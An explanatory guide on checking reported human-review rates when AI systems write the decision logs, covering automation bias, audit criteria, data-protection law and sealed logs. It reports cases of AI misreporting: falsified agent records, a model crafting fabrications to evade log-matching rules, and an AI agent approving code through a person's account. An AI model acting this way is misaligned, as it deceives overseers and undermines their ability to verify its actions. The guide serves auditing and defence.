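# How to verify reported human review rates when AI systems write the logs

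## What a human review rate claims and how it can be wrong

A human review rate is the share of an automated system's decisions that a person reviewed. Hospitals, banks and public offices use artificial intelligence (AI) to read scans, assess loans or draft decisions, and many have staff check the results. When they state how often staff do this, the number often comes from a log that the AI system may well have written. Auditors therefore need to distinguish the *reported review rate*, which is the share the organisation gives, from the *verified review rate*, which is the share of decisions for which evidence not written by the AI system indicates that a person examined the case. The verified rate can be far lower than the reported one, and sometimes nobody can establish it.

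The human review rate matters because laws, companies and the public all treat human review as a safeguard. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems to reduce the risks that technical safeguards cannot remove (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026, *Keeping an Eye on AI*). That duty applies from 2 December 2027 for the uses in the Act's Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I (Zhao, 2026, *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*). In the United States, human review is becoming the default answer to worries about AI in government, both in the White House's policy framework and in state legislation, and Spatola (2026) warns in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that policymakers may mistake the presence of a human for human judgment. Companies cite human involvement as a reason to trust their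 products. Someone whose claim an agency has refused may not appeal, believing that a person has already reviewed it. Researchers also want the figure as a sign of how much people still decide, and some have proposed tracking it to detect a gradual loss of human control.

### From one decision to a percentage

Imagine a benefits agency that uses an AI system to assess claims. A woman applies for help with her rent. The system processes her application and bank statements and recommends refusing the claim. It also writes the first record of the case, with a claim number, the outcome, and perhaps a confidence score and a short explanation.

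A routing rule then places the claim in a queue for a caseworker. Workflow software applies the rule and records the arrival time and the caseworker's name in the queue entry, but a claim that skips the queue has no entry. The rule could easily depend on the confidence score, in which case the AI system's output helps determine which of its decisions a person sees.

When the caseworker opens the claim, her screen shows the AI system's recommendation, a summary of the evidence and two buttons. Opening the bank statements takes a few more clicks. The AI system may have written the summary too. If so, and she reads only this screen, she is comparing the system's conclusion with its own account of the evidence. Some interfaces record which documents she opens and for how long, but others record nothing until she presses a button.

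She presses "confirm", which is the only step at which a person acts. Software turns her click into a log entry with a user account, a status and a time. In the invented agency, the AI system writes this entry. Zhao observes that real AI agents, which carry out tasks by taking actions in other software, also often record their own approvals. Records kept by an independent platform can contain just as little detail. On GitHub, a widely used service for storing and reviewing code, an approval consists of an account, a version of the code, a state and a time (Manji 2026, *Who Approved This?*), none of which shows whether the reviewer read the code.

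At the end of the year, an analyst counts the entries with the status "reviewed" and divides by the number of automated decisions to get the percentage that appears in the annual report. That percentage depends on choices the report's readers don't see, such as whether a claim that came back twice counts once or twice, and whether one click that confirmed a whole batch counts as one review or many.

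Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, sampled 998,481 tool calls (single actions that an AI agent takes through other software, such as running code or sending an email) from its customers' traffic. Its *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that 73% of them appeared to have a human in the loop in some way. According to the paper, Claude itself made the classifications. Privacy rules kept staff from inspecting the underlying data by hand, so they validated the results against internal data where they could. Tasks with many steps weigh more heavily in the sample because it counts actions, not deployments. The figure could also be too low, since customers may have people review the work at a later stage that Anthropic cannot observe. The 73% is best read as a model's estimate of some human involvement, which is a looser standard than a person reviewing a decision.

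Published figures usually come down to two fractions:

reported review rate = decisions with a logged review ÷ all automated decisions

override rate = reviewed decisions that the reviewer changed or rejected ÷ all reviewed decisions

The override rate is weak evidence that reviewers are paying attention, though people sometimes treat it as proof. Careful reviewers of a very accurate system would have a low override rate, but so would reviewers who confirm everything. Distinguishing the two requires the *catch rate*, the share of wrong outputs that reviewers notice and correct. An ordinary log does not contain it because nobody has marked which outputs were wrong. If software also logs reviews that never took place, those false entries will normally be confirmations, so they raise the review rate and lower the override rate.

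The meaning of a review rate depends on what counts as a review. In a *substantive review*, a person with the authority to disagree examines the evidence before deciding. A *nominal review*, or rubber-stamping, is a recorded approval with no real examination of the case. The first definition includes authority because, as Gaube and colleagues argue, an overseer can intervene only with both the understanding to recognise a problem and the control to do something about it. They add that badly designed oversight makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to prevent it. The law has its own tests of when a review is meaningful, but research has been vaguer. Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *LAAF*, reviewed 122 studies of accountability for applications built on language models. They found that the literature invokes human oversight without specifying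 who reviews, what evidence they use or what authority they have to overrule. They also found no shared metrics for human oversight.

### Three questions about any review rate

Anyone who wants to check a reported rate has to answer three questions:

1. Did the recorded event happen?
2. Was the actor a person?
3. Did that person examine the case?

For a single log entry, the three questions build on one another, since a review that never happened had no reviewer. But a percentage can be wrong on any one of them even when it is right on the other two.

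**Did the event happen?** Suppose the caseworkers at the invented agency read every file they open, but some claims sit in the queue until a deadline passes. The workflow software then closes those claims and logs them as "reviewed", because its status field has no value for "expired". The published rate is therefore too high, even though every review that took place was a substantive one by a person.

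Checking the log's format will not reveal this. Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, made 164 variants of three synthetic decision records, giving each variant one defect, and ran them through schema validation, which automatically checks that a record has the required fields in the required form. The validator rejected every variant that lacked a required field and accepted all the others. It even accepted a record in which the claim, the rule and the limits of the decision were empty. Brandes designed further checks that caught more, but a false record passes all of them, because whether a record is true depends on something outside it. People also falsify records, and Brandes cites a survey of 100 practitioners in which some described colleagues who did so.

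Zhao borrows a distinction from financial auditing between *occurrence* (the events in the record happened) and *completeness* (every event that happened is in the record). A logged review that never occurred inflates the review rate's numerator, and an automated decision missing from the log shrinks its denominator, so both errors make the reported rate too high.

Zhao also constructs a teaching case in which a firm states that a person approves every external email its AI agent sends. For one email, the agent's log shows a confirmation under a user's account, and the mail gateway's separate log shows the delivery. But the authorization server, which issues permissions, has no record of an approval covering the email. If the server's log is complete, this one exception contradicts the firm's statement. Someone checking only the agent's log would not have found it.

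**Was the actor a person?** Manji is the technical lead of a startup that makes credit-analysis software. The startup required a colleague to approve each code change before it joined the main version. From 3 October 2026 until the study's cutoff on 16 October, 263 changes went through under this rule, excluding those from automated maintenance bots, and all had a valid approval on record. For 71 of them, the only approval came from an AI coding agent that had submitted it through Manji's account. These approvals took place at the recorded times, after a model had reviewed the changes, but the platform's record cannot show whether a person decided anything.

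Published statistics can contain the same error. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) reports that 89% of the code changes proposed by AI agents in its data received a review or comment from an account other than the author's. It notes that this figure includes comments that a tool wrote and posted from a maintainer's account. In one project, 220 of 283 such changes had a comment of this kind, which stated that AI agents had done the review. For 162 of those 220, it was the only outside comment.

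**Did the person examine the case?** Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of these requests. A person normally makes the click, so the only doubt is whether they paid attention. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an "approval fatigue" in which people stop looking closely at what they approve. The 97% figure alone does not establish this, because most of the requests probably concern safe, routine commands, as the company says, and approving a safe command is right whether or not the user has read it. Anthropic also had a reason to stress the weakness of manual review, since it was announcing a default setting that removes much of it. But if a log counted each of these clicks as a review, it would show a high review rate,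 and nobody could tell from it how many of the commands anyone had read.

### Automation bias

There is good evidence that people check less when a machine has already given an answer. This is part of *automation bias*, the tendency to follow automated recommendations instead of checking them. It leads to errors of *commission*, where a person follows bad advice, and errors of *omission*, where a person misses something because the system did not flag it.

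*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports the founding experiment on automation bias, which compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without a computer aid. The details below come from *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on a study with the same design and results. Eighty students tracked a moving target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map, and had to respond to 100 events over eight trials. Half had an aid that announced events and recommended actions. The experimenters told this half that the aid could make mistakes and that the gauges and the map were always right.

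The aid gave no alert for six events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of them (about 41%), while students without the aid missed 0.18 (3%). On six other occasions, the aid made a recommendation that the instruments contradicted. Students followed these recommendations an average of 3.92 times (about 65%). One student never followed them, and almost a quarter followed them every time.

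Across all 100 events, students with the aid responded correctly to about 89, compared with 84 for those without it. An organisation can therefore be right that its system improves the average decision even though its reviewers fail on the cases the review is meant to catch.

This may not fully carry over to a caseworker reviewing a file, who has no joystick to hold steady and has minutes where the students had seconds. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), a review of the research, ties complacency, meaning reduced attention to an automated system, to conditions in which several tasks compete for a person's attention. A caseworker with a full queue, a ringing phone and a daily target is much closer to those conditions than one with a short queue and time to read.

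The two kinds of error also leave different records. If the invented agency's system wrongly recommends a refusal and the caseworker confirms it, the bad advice is on file, and someone who reopens the case can find it. If the system fails to flag that the applicant qualifies for a higher payment, and the caseworker checks only what is on her screen, the log shows a reviewed and confirmed decision with no sign of the error.

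Asking reviewers whether they check does not solve the problem. The students with the aid estimated its reliability at about 81%, when it was 94%, and still followed its wrong advice. *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (Aviation Today, 2000) describes similar behavior by professional pilots in flight simulator trials. The experimenters reminded the pilots beforehand that five other indicators of an engine fire were available. Virtually all of them then shut down an engine in response to a false fire message, but afterwards stated in a questionnaire that such a message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. They presumably answered in good faith, yet their answers did not match what they had just done.

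## Stating the claim so that it can be checked

Suppose the invented benefits agency publishes this sentence, based on one month of invented figures: "Our staff review 90% of automated decisions." In 20 working days, the AI system drafts 100,000 decisions. Its log shows 90,000 of them as reviewed, so the reported review rate is 90%. The agency's 30 reviewers override 1,800 of those 90,000, an override rate of 2%.

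An auditor could not test this sentence even with every log, because it doesn't specify the period, what counts as a decision or a review, or which records should be used to check it. If she chose the definitions after seeing the data, she could pick ones that gave the result she expected, and the agency could dispute any that went against it. She and the agency therefore need to agree on the definitions before she sees the data.

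### Four things to fix in advance

Zhao adapts a method for this from assurance work, in which an accountant checks another party's statement and reports on it. Under the international standard ISAE 3000, the accountant first asks whether there are suitable criteria for judging the statement and whether she can obtain the evidence. Zhao calls a claim about an AI agent *auditable* when its parties have specified four things before anyone reaches a verdict:

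- the policy that each action should meet, including its version
- the actions and the period that the claim covers
- the records that would settle the claim, which the auditor must be able to obtain, and who writes each of them
- the decision rule that leads from the records to a verdict

The claim "Our agent is safe" fails this test, whatever the logs contain. The list includes the logs' writers because an auditor can't judge how far to trust a record without knowing who wrote it and who could have changed it.

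Zhao allows three verdicts on a claim that every action met a policy. The claim is *contradicted* if the records show that even one action broke the policy. If the breach is something missing, such as an approval, the record that should contain it must be complete for the relevant period. The claim is *supported* if there is evidence that the records captured every action and that each one complied. Otherwise it is *undecidable*, and the auditor names the record that would have settled it.

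Such a claim is much easier to refute than to support, because one email without an approval refutes a claim about a million emails, while support requires records that would show any breach. A log that the AI system writes cannot meet that standard alone, because the system could have left the breach out. Zhao proves this under a simple model.

### The email case

Zhao applies the method to the previous section's invented firm, which states that a person approves every external email its AI agent sends. The agent reads a folder of documents, summarises them and emails them to people outside the firm.

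The rewritten claim is that every email with an attachment that the agent sent to an external address in March 2026 met policy P-7, version 3. Under P-7, each such email must be covered by a *grant*, a permission from the firm's authorization server that specifies the recipient and the attachment's hash (a fingerprint that changes if the file does). A signed-in person must approve the grant before the email is sent. This is narrower than the firm's original claim because it excludes emails without attachments and lets a person approve several documents for one recipient at once.

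The records are a log the agent writes itself, the authorization server's log of grants, and the mail gateway's log of deliveries. Every external email must pass through the gateway.

An auditor who receives only the agent's configuration can see that the agent may email any address and that someone has set up an approval step. They cannot tell whether the claim about March is true, since a configuration contains no emails. This matters because organisations often offer a description of the approval step as their first proof of human review.

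With all three logs, she can check whether an individual email complied with P-7. One sent on 4 March did: the agent's log identifies a grant, the server logged a user's approval of it at 10:02:11, and the gateway logged the delivery four seconds later with the same recipient and a matching hash. The email from the previous section, sent on 6 March to a press address, has a confirmation but no grant. If the server's log is complete, nobody approved that email in the way P-7 requires, so the claim about March as a whole is false, though the user may still have meant to send it.

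For another email, the agent's log lists no grant, and the firm lost the server's log for that hour when it moved its storage. Zhao classifies this email as undecidable, because someone may have approved it even though no surviving record shows an approval. The gateway also recorded an email from the agent's account that is missing from the agent's log, although that log is signed and passes every check for tampering. Someone else may have used the account, so this email is undecidable too.

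An organisation might prefer "undecidable" to "contradicted", which gives it a reason to keep poor records. Zhao proposes reporting a lost log as a record-keeping failure, separately from the verdict. That helps, but a reader who sees only the verdict will miss it. Zhao leaves open who should bear the uncertainty when a record lacks the needed information. A court has to decide that question, and in a case about Uber the court ruled against the company.

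The method is also untested. Zhao proposes testing it by planting known violations in a set of records, deleting some of the evidence and scoring the verdicts, but has not run this test. Even a supported claim about approvals would not establish that anyone read the attachments, because the records don't show what the approver understood. To measure substantive review, the policy has to name reviewer actions that leave a trace, such as opening the claimant's bank statements.

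### What the law accepts as a review

Data protection law is a useful source for a definition of review because courts and regulators have already had to apply one. Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, such as the refusal of a social benefit. These decisions are allowed only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining automated decision-making*). Article 22 does not apply if a person is meaningfully involved, so organisations have a legal incentive to report human review.

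European data protection authorities anticipated this in guidelines adopted in 2017 and revised in 2018. According to Rijo's summary, a decision still falls under Article 22 if the reviewer rubber-stamps the system's scores. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this test on 4 April 2023. Uber had deactivated drivers' accounts on suspicion of fraud, and the drivers wanted to know how it had made those decisions. Uber claimed that members of its Risk team in Kraków had manually investigated each case after a signal of possible fraud, which in effect was a claim of a 100% review rate. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the case, Uber failed to show that this work was much more than a "purely symbolic act". The court had no examples or figures for cases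 in which the team had contacted a driver after the first block and based its decision on that conversation. The summary's closing lines contradict this by describing the human involvement as real, but Eurofound, the EU agency for living and working conditions, also reports that the court rejected Uber's "human in the loop" argument.

According to *Uber judgment*, a commentary by the law firm BDK Advokati, the court concluded that Uber had wrongly refused information to three of the four plaintiffs. The ruling therefore concerned a right to information and set no general standard for measuring review, but it shows what a court may look for. Uber had named the team, its location and its task, and the court still wanted evidence that the team's work had affected outcomes. Zhao's auditor might have had to answer "undecidable" without that evidence, but the court counted its absence against Uber.

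Uber's account deactivations have since led to a much larger penalty. The Dutch data protection authority fined the company €824,990,000 for fully automated decisions about drivers between 2018 and 2022 and for telling drivers too little about them, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber has appealed, and there is no final judgment. A spokesperson responded that the company's policies include human reviews, Sterling reports in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. Both statements could be true, because a policy that provides for reviews, like the approval step in the email agent's configuration, does not show that the reviews took place.

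The United Kingdom changed its version of these rules through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. The new articles took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions. Erskine-Fox writes in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the law has moved from a general ban with exceptions to permitting automated decisions with safeguards. Tighter restrictions remain where a decision relies on sensitive data such as health information. A benefits agency often handles such data, so it may still need to show that people were involved.

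The new text defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), explained in draft guidance of 31 March 2026 what it takes "meaningful" to require. Under the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) (ADM stands for automated decision-making), the reviewer should:

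- assess the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome
- be able to influence that outcome
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision
- have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks
- take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision

The draft applies these criteria to every decision about a person. The ICO explains that occasional spot checks are not enough because they leave some decisions unchecked. Any percentage is therefore limited evidence of compliance. Even if the invented agency's 90% were exact, 10,000 people would have received a decision that nobody reviewed, and the agency would need a lawful basis and safeguards for each of those decisions.

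The guidance is still a draft. The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published on 13 November, lists the final version among its forthcoming work, and the previous version stands until the final one is published. According to Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*, a statutory code of practice, which courts will have to take into account, is not expected to take effect until 2027. Ministers may also define "meaningful" in secondary legislation. An auditor who borrows a legal definition should therefore include its date in the claim, just as Zhao's firm names version 3 of its policy.

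Some legal criteria are easier to check than others. Timestamps can show whether a review came before the decision took effect, and training records and account permissions bear on the reviewer's competence and formal authority. Practical authority is harder to establish. The law firm DLA Piper points out in *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026) that a reviewer who disagrees with a system may have to justify herself more than one who agrees, and that in a busy office this can turn a recommendation into the actual decision. The ICO's *Human review*, part of its audit toolkit, asks organisations to give reviewers a manageable caseload and to log the reasons for each override. But if only overrides need reasons, logging them could itself make disagreeing more burdensome.

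### Choices that move the percentage

The review rate depends on which cases the agency includes in the denominator. The invented agency divides 90,000 reviews by 100,000 drafted decisions, which gives 90%. If it counted only the claims that its routing rule sent to a caseworker, and each of those had a logged review, the rate for that month would be 100%. If the system had also closed another 20,000 applications because it judged their evidence too weak, and the agency had left them out as "administrative" closures, including them would lower the rate to 75%.

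The ICO's draft helps to decide which of these count. A decision involves some evaluation of personal information, so a system that only applies a simple rule written by a person is not making a decision of its own. On this view, rejecting a form for lacking a signature would probably not count, but judging that the evidence is too weak would. An earlier output may also count. In its SCHUFA ruling of 7 December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. If the agency's caseworkers rely heavily on the system's recommendation, it may be misleading to treat it as a mere draft. The ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026) warns that an organisation that misidentifies the decision can more easily misjudge whether a person was meaningfully involved at the right point.

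**Batch approvals.** A caseworker who selects 500 claims and presses "confirm" once adds half a percentage point to the agency's rate. Zhao's email policy accepts batches. Zhao argues that approving actions one at a time may encourage automation bias, and that an auditor can still check a batch with clear limits. That is reasonable for ten documents going to one recipient. But 500 benefit claims come from 500 people with different evidence, and a single click cannot show that anyone considered each person's circumstances. The agency should count the claims as reviewed only if other records show work on the individual files.

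The ICO's draft requires the human involvement to come before the organisation applies the decision, while the reviewer can still change it. If an agency stops a woman's rent payments on Monday and a caseworker examines her file on Thursday, the log shows a reviewed decision, but she has already gone three days without support. Reviews on appeal are also valuable, and the GDPR gives people a right to human intervention after some automated decisions, but these reviews protect only people who complain, so they should be reported separately. To tell the two apart, an auditor needs to know when the review took place and when the letter went out or the payment changed. The AI system's log may contain only the time of the review.

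### The agency's claim in checkable form

After making these choices, the auditor can fill in a worksheet like the one Zhao uses for the email case. The agency's details are all invented.

| Element | Entry |
|---|---|
| Published claim | "Our staff review 90% of automated decisions." |
| Policy and version | Review policy, version 1: before the decision takes effect, a caseworker with authority to change it opens the claimant's evidence and then decides on that claim individually. |
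| Decisions and period | Every decision to grant, refuse, change or stop a benefit that the AI system drafted during the month's 20 working days, whether or not it entered a caseworker's queue. The system's log contains 100,000. |
| Records and writers | Decisions and reviews (AI system); queue entries (workflow software); staff sign-ins (identity system); opened files (document store); letters and payments (mailing and payment systems). |
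| Decision rule | Supported if evidence from outside the AI system shows that at least 89.5% of decisions met the policy. Contradicted if it shows that more than 10.5% did not. Otherwise undecidable, with the missing record named. |
| Out of reach | What the caseworker understood, and whether the agency complied with the law. |

Zhao's verdicts are for claims about *every* action. A claim of 90% needs a different decision rule because a single exception cannot refute it. Suppose that of *N* decisions, *c* are shown to have met the policy, *f* are shown not to have met it, and the remaining *u* are unresolved. The true share lies between *c*/*N*, if none of the unresolved decisions met the policy, and (*c* + *u*)/*N*, if all of them did. The claim is supported if the lower figure reaches the threshold and contradicted if the higher figure falls short of it.

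The threshold is 89.5% because the agency published a whole number, and 89.5% is the lowest rate that rounds to 90%. The claim also needs some tolerance for error, because otherwise one bad entry among the 90,000 would contradict it. Zhao leaves open how large an error has to be before it matters, so the parties must decide this themselves.

The agency has less margin for error than it might expect, because its own log lists 10,000 decisions as unreviewed. If the log's total is right, the claim fails once the auditor shows that 501 of the 90,000 logged reviews, or about 0.6%, did not meet the policy. To support the claim, she would need evidence that 89,500 of them did. If the document store keeps no record of who opened which file, she will probably have to answer "undecidable", however diligent the caseworkers were. The agency is better off discovering this while filling in the worksheet,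 when it can still start keeping that record for the following month.

A claimant who reads that staff review 90% of decisions will surely assume that someone looks at the file. The agency may object that it never promised that caseworkers would open the evidence, and that by "review" it meant only that a person confirmed the result. The objection has some merit, because an auditor can contradict almost any claim by defining its terms strictly enough. The fairest solution is to fill in two worksheets, one for confirmation by a person before the decision takes effect and one for substantive review, and to publish both results. If the agency will defend only the weaker claim, it should change its sentence to "Our staff confirm 90% of automated decisions".

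## Testing the log against records the system does not write

The agency's worksheet lists one record that the AI system writes and several that other software keeps. The published 90% comes entirely from the AI system's log. If an auditor questions that log, the agency may cite sound cryptography that makes it "tamper-proof", meaning that it protects entries from being changed later. This does not prevent the AI system from leaving out a decision or writing "reviewed" beside a claim nobody opened.

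### What a sealed log proves

In a *hash chain*, each log entry contains the hash, or fingerprint, of the entry before it. Suppose entry 40,000 in the agency's log marks a refusal as "not reviewed", and an employee later changes it to "reviewed". The entry's hash changes too, and no longer matches the one stored in entry 40,001. Anyone who recomputes the hashes will find the mismatch.

But the employee can also recompute every hash in order from entry 40,001 to the end, which gives him a new chain with no break in it. A *digital signature* makes this harder. The log's writer signs each entry with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed exactly that text. An employee without the secret key can't re-sign the entries he changed, but if the AI system holds the key, both the system and whoever runs it can.

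An *outside checkpoint* makes changes to earlier entries detectable, even when the key's holder makes them. Every evening, the agency sends the latest hash to someone it does not control, such as the auditor. That hash depends on every entry before it, so a rewritten chain will not reproduce it. The agency can still rewrite entries logged since the last checkpoint without being detected, which is a reason to send hashes often.

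In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) tested these layers one at a time on synthetic logs of 10,000 entries, tampering with each log at ten positions. A hash chain alone revealed every reordering and nine out of ten edits and deletions. It missed changes to the final entry because no later entry could reveal them. They then added *Merkle trees*, which combine the hashes of a batch of entries (here 100) into a single hash called the root. This revealed changes to the final entry as well.

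Neither layer detected a *fork*, in which an operator keeps two versions of a log with the same beginning and shows them to different people. Each version was internally consistent, and only a comparison with roots stored outside the system exposed the second one. The researchers created the attacks themselves, so the results mainly confirm that the design works as intended.

When checkpoints rely on a timestamping service or a public log of hashes, the parties have to trust its operator. A public blockchain removes the need to agree on an operator in advance, but Bindschaedler and colleagues think this is worth the trouble mainly when the parties share no neutral intermediary. An agency and its auditor can usually agree on one. Cost is hardly an obstacle either way. The study projects that anchoring 100,000 events, the number of decisions the agency logs in a month, would cost about $2.30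 on a low-fee blockchain.

The same study explicitly excludes completeness from its goals. The recorder protects the events that reach it but cannot show that every event did. It also cannot guarantee that entries written after an attacker takes over the machine are true. A similar limit applies from the first entry when an AI system writes its own log.

### The same-records argument

Zhao proves this weakness by comparing two possible histories of an AI agent that sends emails. In the first, the agent sends two emails, both with valid approval, and logs both. In the second, it also sends a third email without approval and leaves it out of the log. The two histories produce identical logs, including every hash and signature.

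The claim that every email had an approval is true in the first history and false in the second. An auditor who reads only this log has the same evidence in both, so she has to give the same verdict in both. "Supported" would be wrong in the second history and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first, so a *sound* rule, one that never gives either verdict wrongly, can only return "undecidable".

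The argument applies beyond this example. No sound rule can return "supported" if the agent could have sent one more unapproved email without changing the records the auditor reads. Signatures and checkpoints do not change this, because an email that was never logged does not alter any signed entry.

A version of this argument also covers approvals, and it matters more for human review. If only the audited party records them, the log could contain the same approvals even if nobody had approved anything. This is true of the agency's 90,000 logged reviews.

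The proof rests on a model with several assumptions:

- The audited party may leave out actions it took but never records actions it did not take.
- An independent writer, such as a mail gateway run by another team, is outside that party's control and accurately records whatever passes through it.
- The audited party cannot alter or forge the independent writer's records.
- An approval that an independent writer records under a signed-in account came from the account's holder.

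Real systems can break all of these assumptions. Gateways have faults, and the last assumption failed at Manji's startup, where an AI agent issued approvals through his account. Such failures mostly weaken what an auditor can conclude from the second record. The central step requires only that two different histories could leave the same evidence.

A better objection is that the standard is too strict, since auditors rarely rule out every possible violation. A well-tested log that has matched other records for years is surely some evidence, even if it proves nothing. Zhao sets aside sampling, and a working auditor would also allow some margin for error, as the worksheet does with its threshold of 89.5%. But if 559 decisions, about 0.6% of the month's total, went unlogged and unreviewed, the review rate would fall below that threshold and the log would look the same. The auditor should ask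 the agency how it would notice that many missing decisions.

Refuting a claim is still easier than confirming it. If the permissions log is complete, the email without a permission proves the claim false, however many other records are missing. An auditor can likewise refute a percentage without accounting for every decision. She can also give more weight to entries that count against the agency, such as the 10,000 decisions its log marks as unreviewed, because the agency had little reason to invent them.

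### An experiment with false records

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) exam ​ines how often such gaps occur, and who notices them, in *harnesses*, the programs that run AI agents. A harness passes messages between the AI model and its tools, and it also writes the record of what happened. The study covered coding agents and no human review, so its figures don't transfer directly to a benefits agency, but there too one system both acts and writes the record of its actions.

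An audit of the source code of sixteen agent frameworks found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Thirteen had nothing of the kind, and the other three had only a log that the framework wrote itself. Language models scored the frameworks and had to cite a file and line for each verdict. A model from a second company agreed on fifteen of the sixteen and also found no framework that passed. People rechecked some of the audit's other findings, but not this one. The audit left out products whose source code is not public, so a buyer of one would have to ask the vendor whether it keeps such a record.

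The researchers next tested sealed logs. They gave aider, a coding agent, a hash chain over its own record and then made it falsify that record. In 14 runs aider left out the AI model's reply, and in 14 others it added a statement, which the model had never produced, that all the software tests had passed. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs.

Records also lost content when nobody had interfered with them. SWE-agent, another coding agent, accepts only one tool call at a time. When the AI model sent several together, SWE-agent rejected the reply, prompted it for a single call and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. It also dropped calls that contained a setting it did not accept. In one set of 28 runs, the saved records lacked 37 of the model's 412 tool calls. The gaps affected 19 runs, but every record looked complete. An organisation with gaps like these may not know about them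 and has not necessarily been dishonest.

**Readers of a single record.** The researchers copied 115 records and made one careful change to each copy, removing, changing or adding something. Twenty volunteers then judged the originals and the altered copies, with three readers for each. By majority vote, they flagged 37% of the altered copies and 10% of the originals as altered. The volunteers were acquaintances of the researchers, and professional auditors might do better. Like the volunteers, though, auditors would have no original for comparison. AI models also made errors on the same records. Claude Sonnet 5 detected 49% of the alterations and wrongly flagged 5% of the originals. Gemini 3.1 Pro detected 85% but wrongly flagged 42% of the originals.

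A *second writer* is a party or system outside the AI system's control that keeps its own record of the same events. In this study it was a program outside the harness that logged every message between the harness and the AI model, the processes that ran, and the files that changed. Simple matching rules then compared this ledger with the harness's record. They classed any ledger entry missing from the record as an omission, and any record entry with no match in the ledger as a fabrication or a rewrite.

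For the strictest test, the researchers fixed every rule before the 84 new runs took place. The comparison found 64 of 66 alterations. The check for fabrications and rewrites flagged none of the 84 clean records. The check for omissions flagged 15, all of them SWE-agent records that really lacked tool calls. To check that the rules were not too lenient, the researchers also compared clean records with the ledger of a different task, and every comparison raised an alarm.

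In an earlier test on 115 clean records, the comparison raised 37 false alarms under the exceptions that the researchers had named in advance. After they read those records and added more exceptions, it raised one. The added exceptions were reasonable, since most covered a final tool result that the harness never sends back to the model. But someone who writes exceptions after seeing the mismatches can explain away nearly any of them, so the 84 later runs are better evidence.

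The ledger also missed some false information. In one experiment, the researchers changed a failed software test into a passed one before the result reached either the AI model or the record. The ledger's message log then contained the same false result. Only its process log exposed the change, by showing that the test program had ended with an error code, and it did this in all 11 runs in which a test had failed. In another experiment, an AI model that knew the matching rules tried to get 100 fabrications past them. The rules stopped all 65 that used new text but none of the 35 that repeated a genuine sentence, because they checked only whether that sentence appeared somewhere in the ledger. A revised rule, which let each ledger entry match only one entry in the record, stopped all 50 attempts in the second round.

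Dai and colleagues tested five harnesses on fourteen tasks of at most seven minutes each, with themselves as the only operator. They had to assume that this operator was honest. They could check that assumption for the 84 runs because the AI model's provider had kept its own copies of all 708 calls, and these matched the ledger exactly. Nobody has run a comparable test on logs of human review.

### Choosing a second writer

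Few organisations will build a ledger like that one, and many do not need to. A benefit decision has effects outside the AI system that other parties record for their own reasons. A bank records payments because its customers expect correct balances, and a postal contractor counts letters because it bills for them.

| Second writer | What its record can confirm | What it misses | Possible dependence on the AI system |
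|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | Payments that left the agency's account | Refusals and other decisions that moved no money | The system may supply the reference that links a payment to a claim |
| Postal contractor | Letters printed and posted | Decisions sent electronically or never sent | The "record" may be a copy of the print list that the system uploaded |
| Mail gateway | Emails delivered, with recipient and time | Letters and messages on the agency's website | The system and the staff may send from the same account |
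| Document store | Files opened, with account and time | Whether anyone read them | The system may open files itself or have the right to edit the access log |

The last column matters most, because a record kept by another company can still be a copy of what the AI system sent it. If the postal contractor's file is only the list of print jobs it received, a letter that the system wrongly listed as sent will appear in both records, much like the false test result in the experiment above. A count from the machine that seals the envelopes is better because the machine counts the letters themselves.

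Access rights can also make one record depend on another. At first, the two writers in the *Hearsay* study shared one database login, and the harness inherited the connection details, so it could have added entries in the second writer's name. None of the harnesses did, and the researchers later gave each writer its own login and blocked every other route out. The agency's auditor can ask which accounts can add or delete entries in the document store's access log, and whether the AI system runs under any of them. If the AI system has administrator rights there, the document store no longer counts as a second writer.

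The auditor should also get the record directly from the party that keeps it. If the agency's own staff ask the postal contractor for "all letters about logged decisions" and pass on the result, every letter will match the log, because the request excluded letters about unlogged decisions. *Notarized Agents* (2026), a proposal for receipts attested by the receiver of an AI agent's action, points out a similar problem: someone who asks a log for matching receipts cannot tell whether the operator has left some out. Its remedies include downloading the whole log and searching it oneself, or sending the receipts to several independent logs so that one dishonest operator can't hide a receipt. The auditor can follow the first by asking the contractor for every letter it posted for the agency that month.

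A full export contains more personal data than a filtered one, which is a serious drawback for a benefits agency. Zhao recommends that the second record keep only the fields the decision rule uses, with limits on access and retention. The auditor needs the claim number, date and type of letter, but not the text, which may mention an illness or a debt.

All this is easiest to arrange before the system goes live. Zhao suggests routing every important action through a component that the AI agent does not control, such as a gateway, and having that component write its own record. Guidance could then require organisations to name a second writer for each kind of action and to compare the two records routinely.

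### Reconciling the two records

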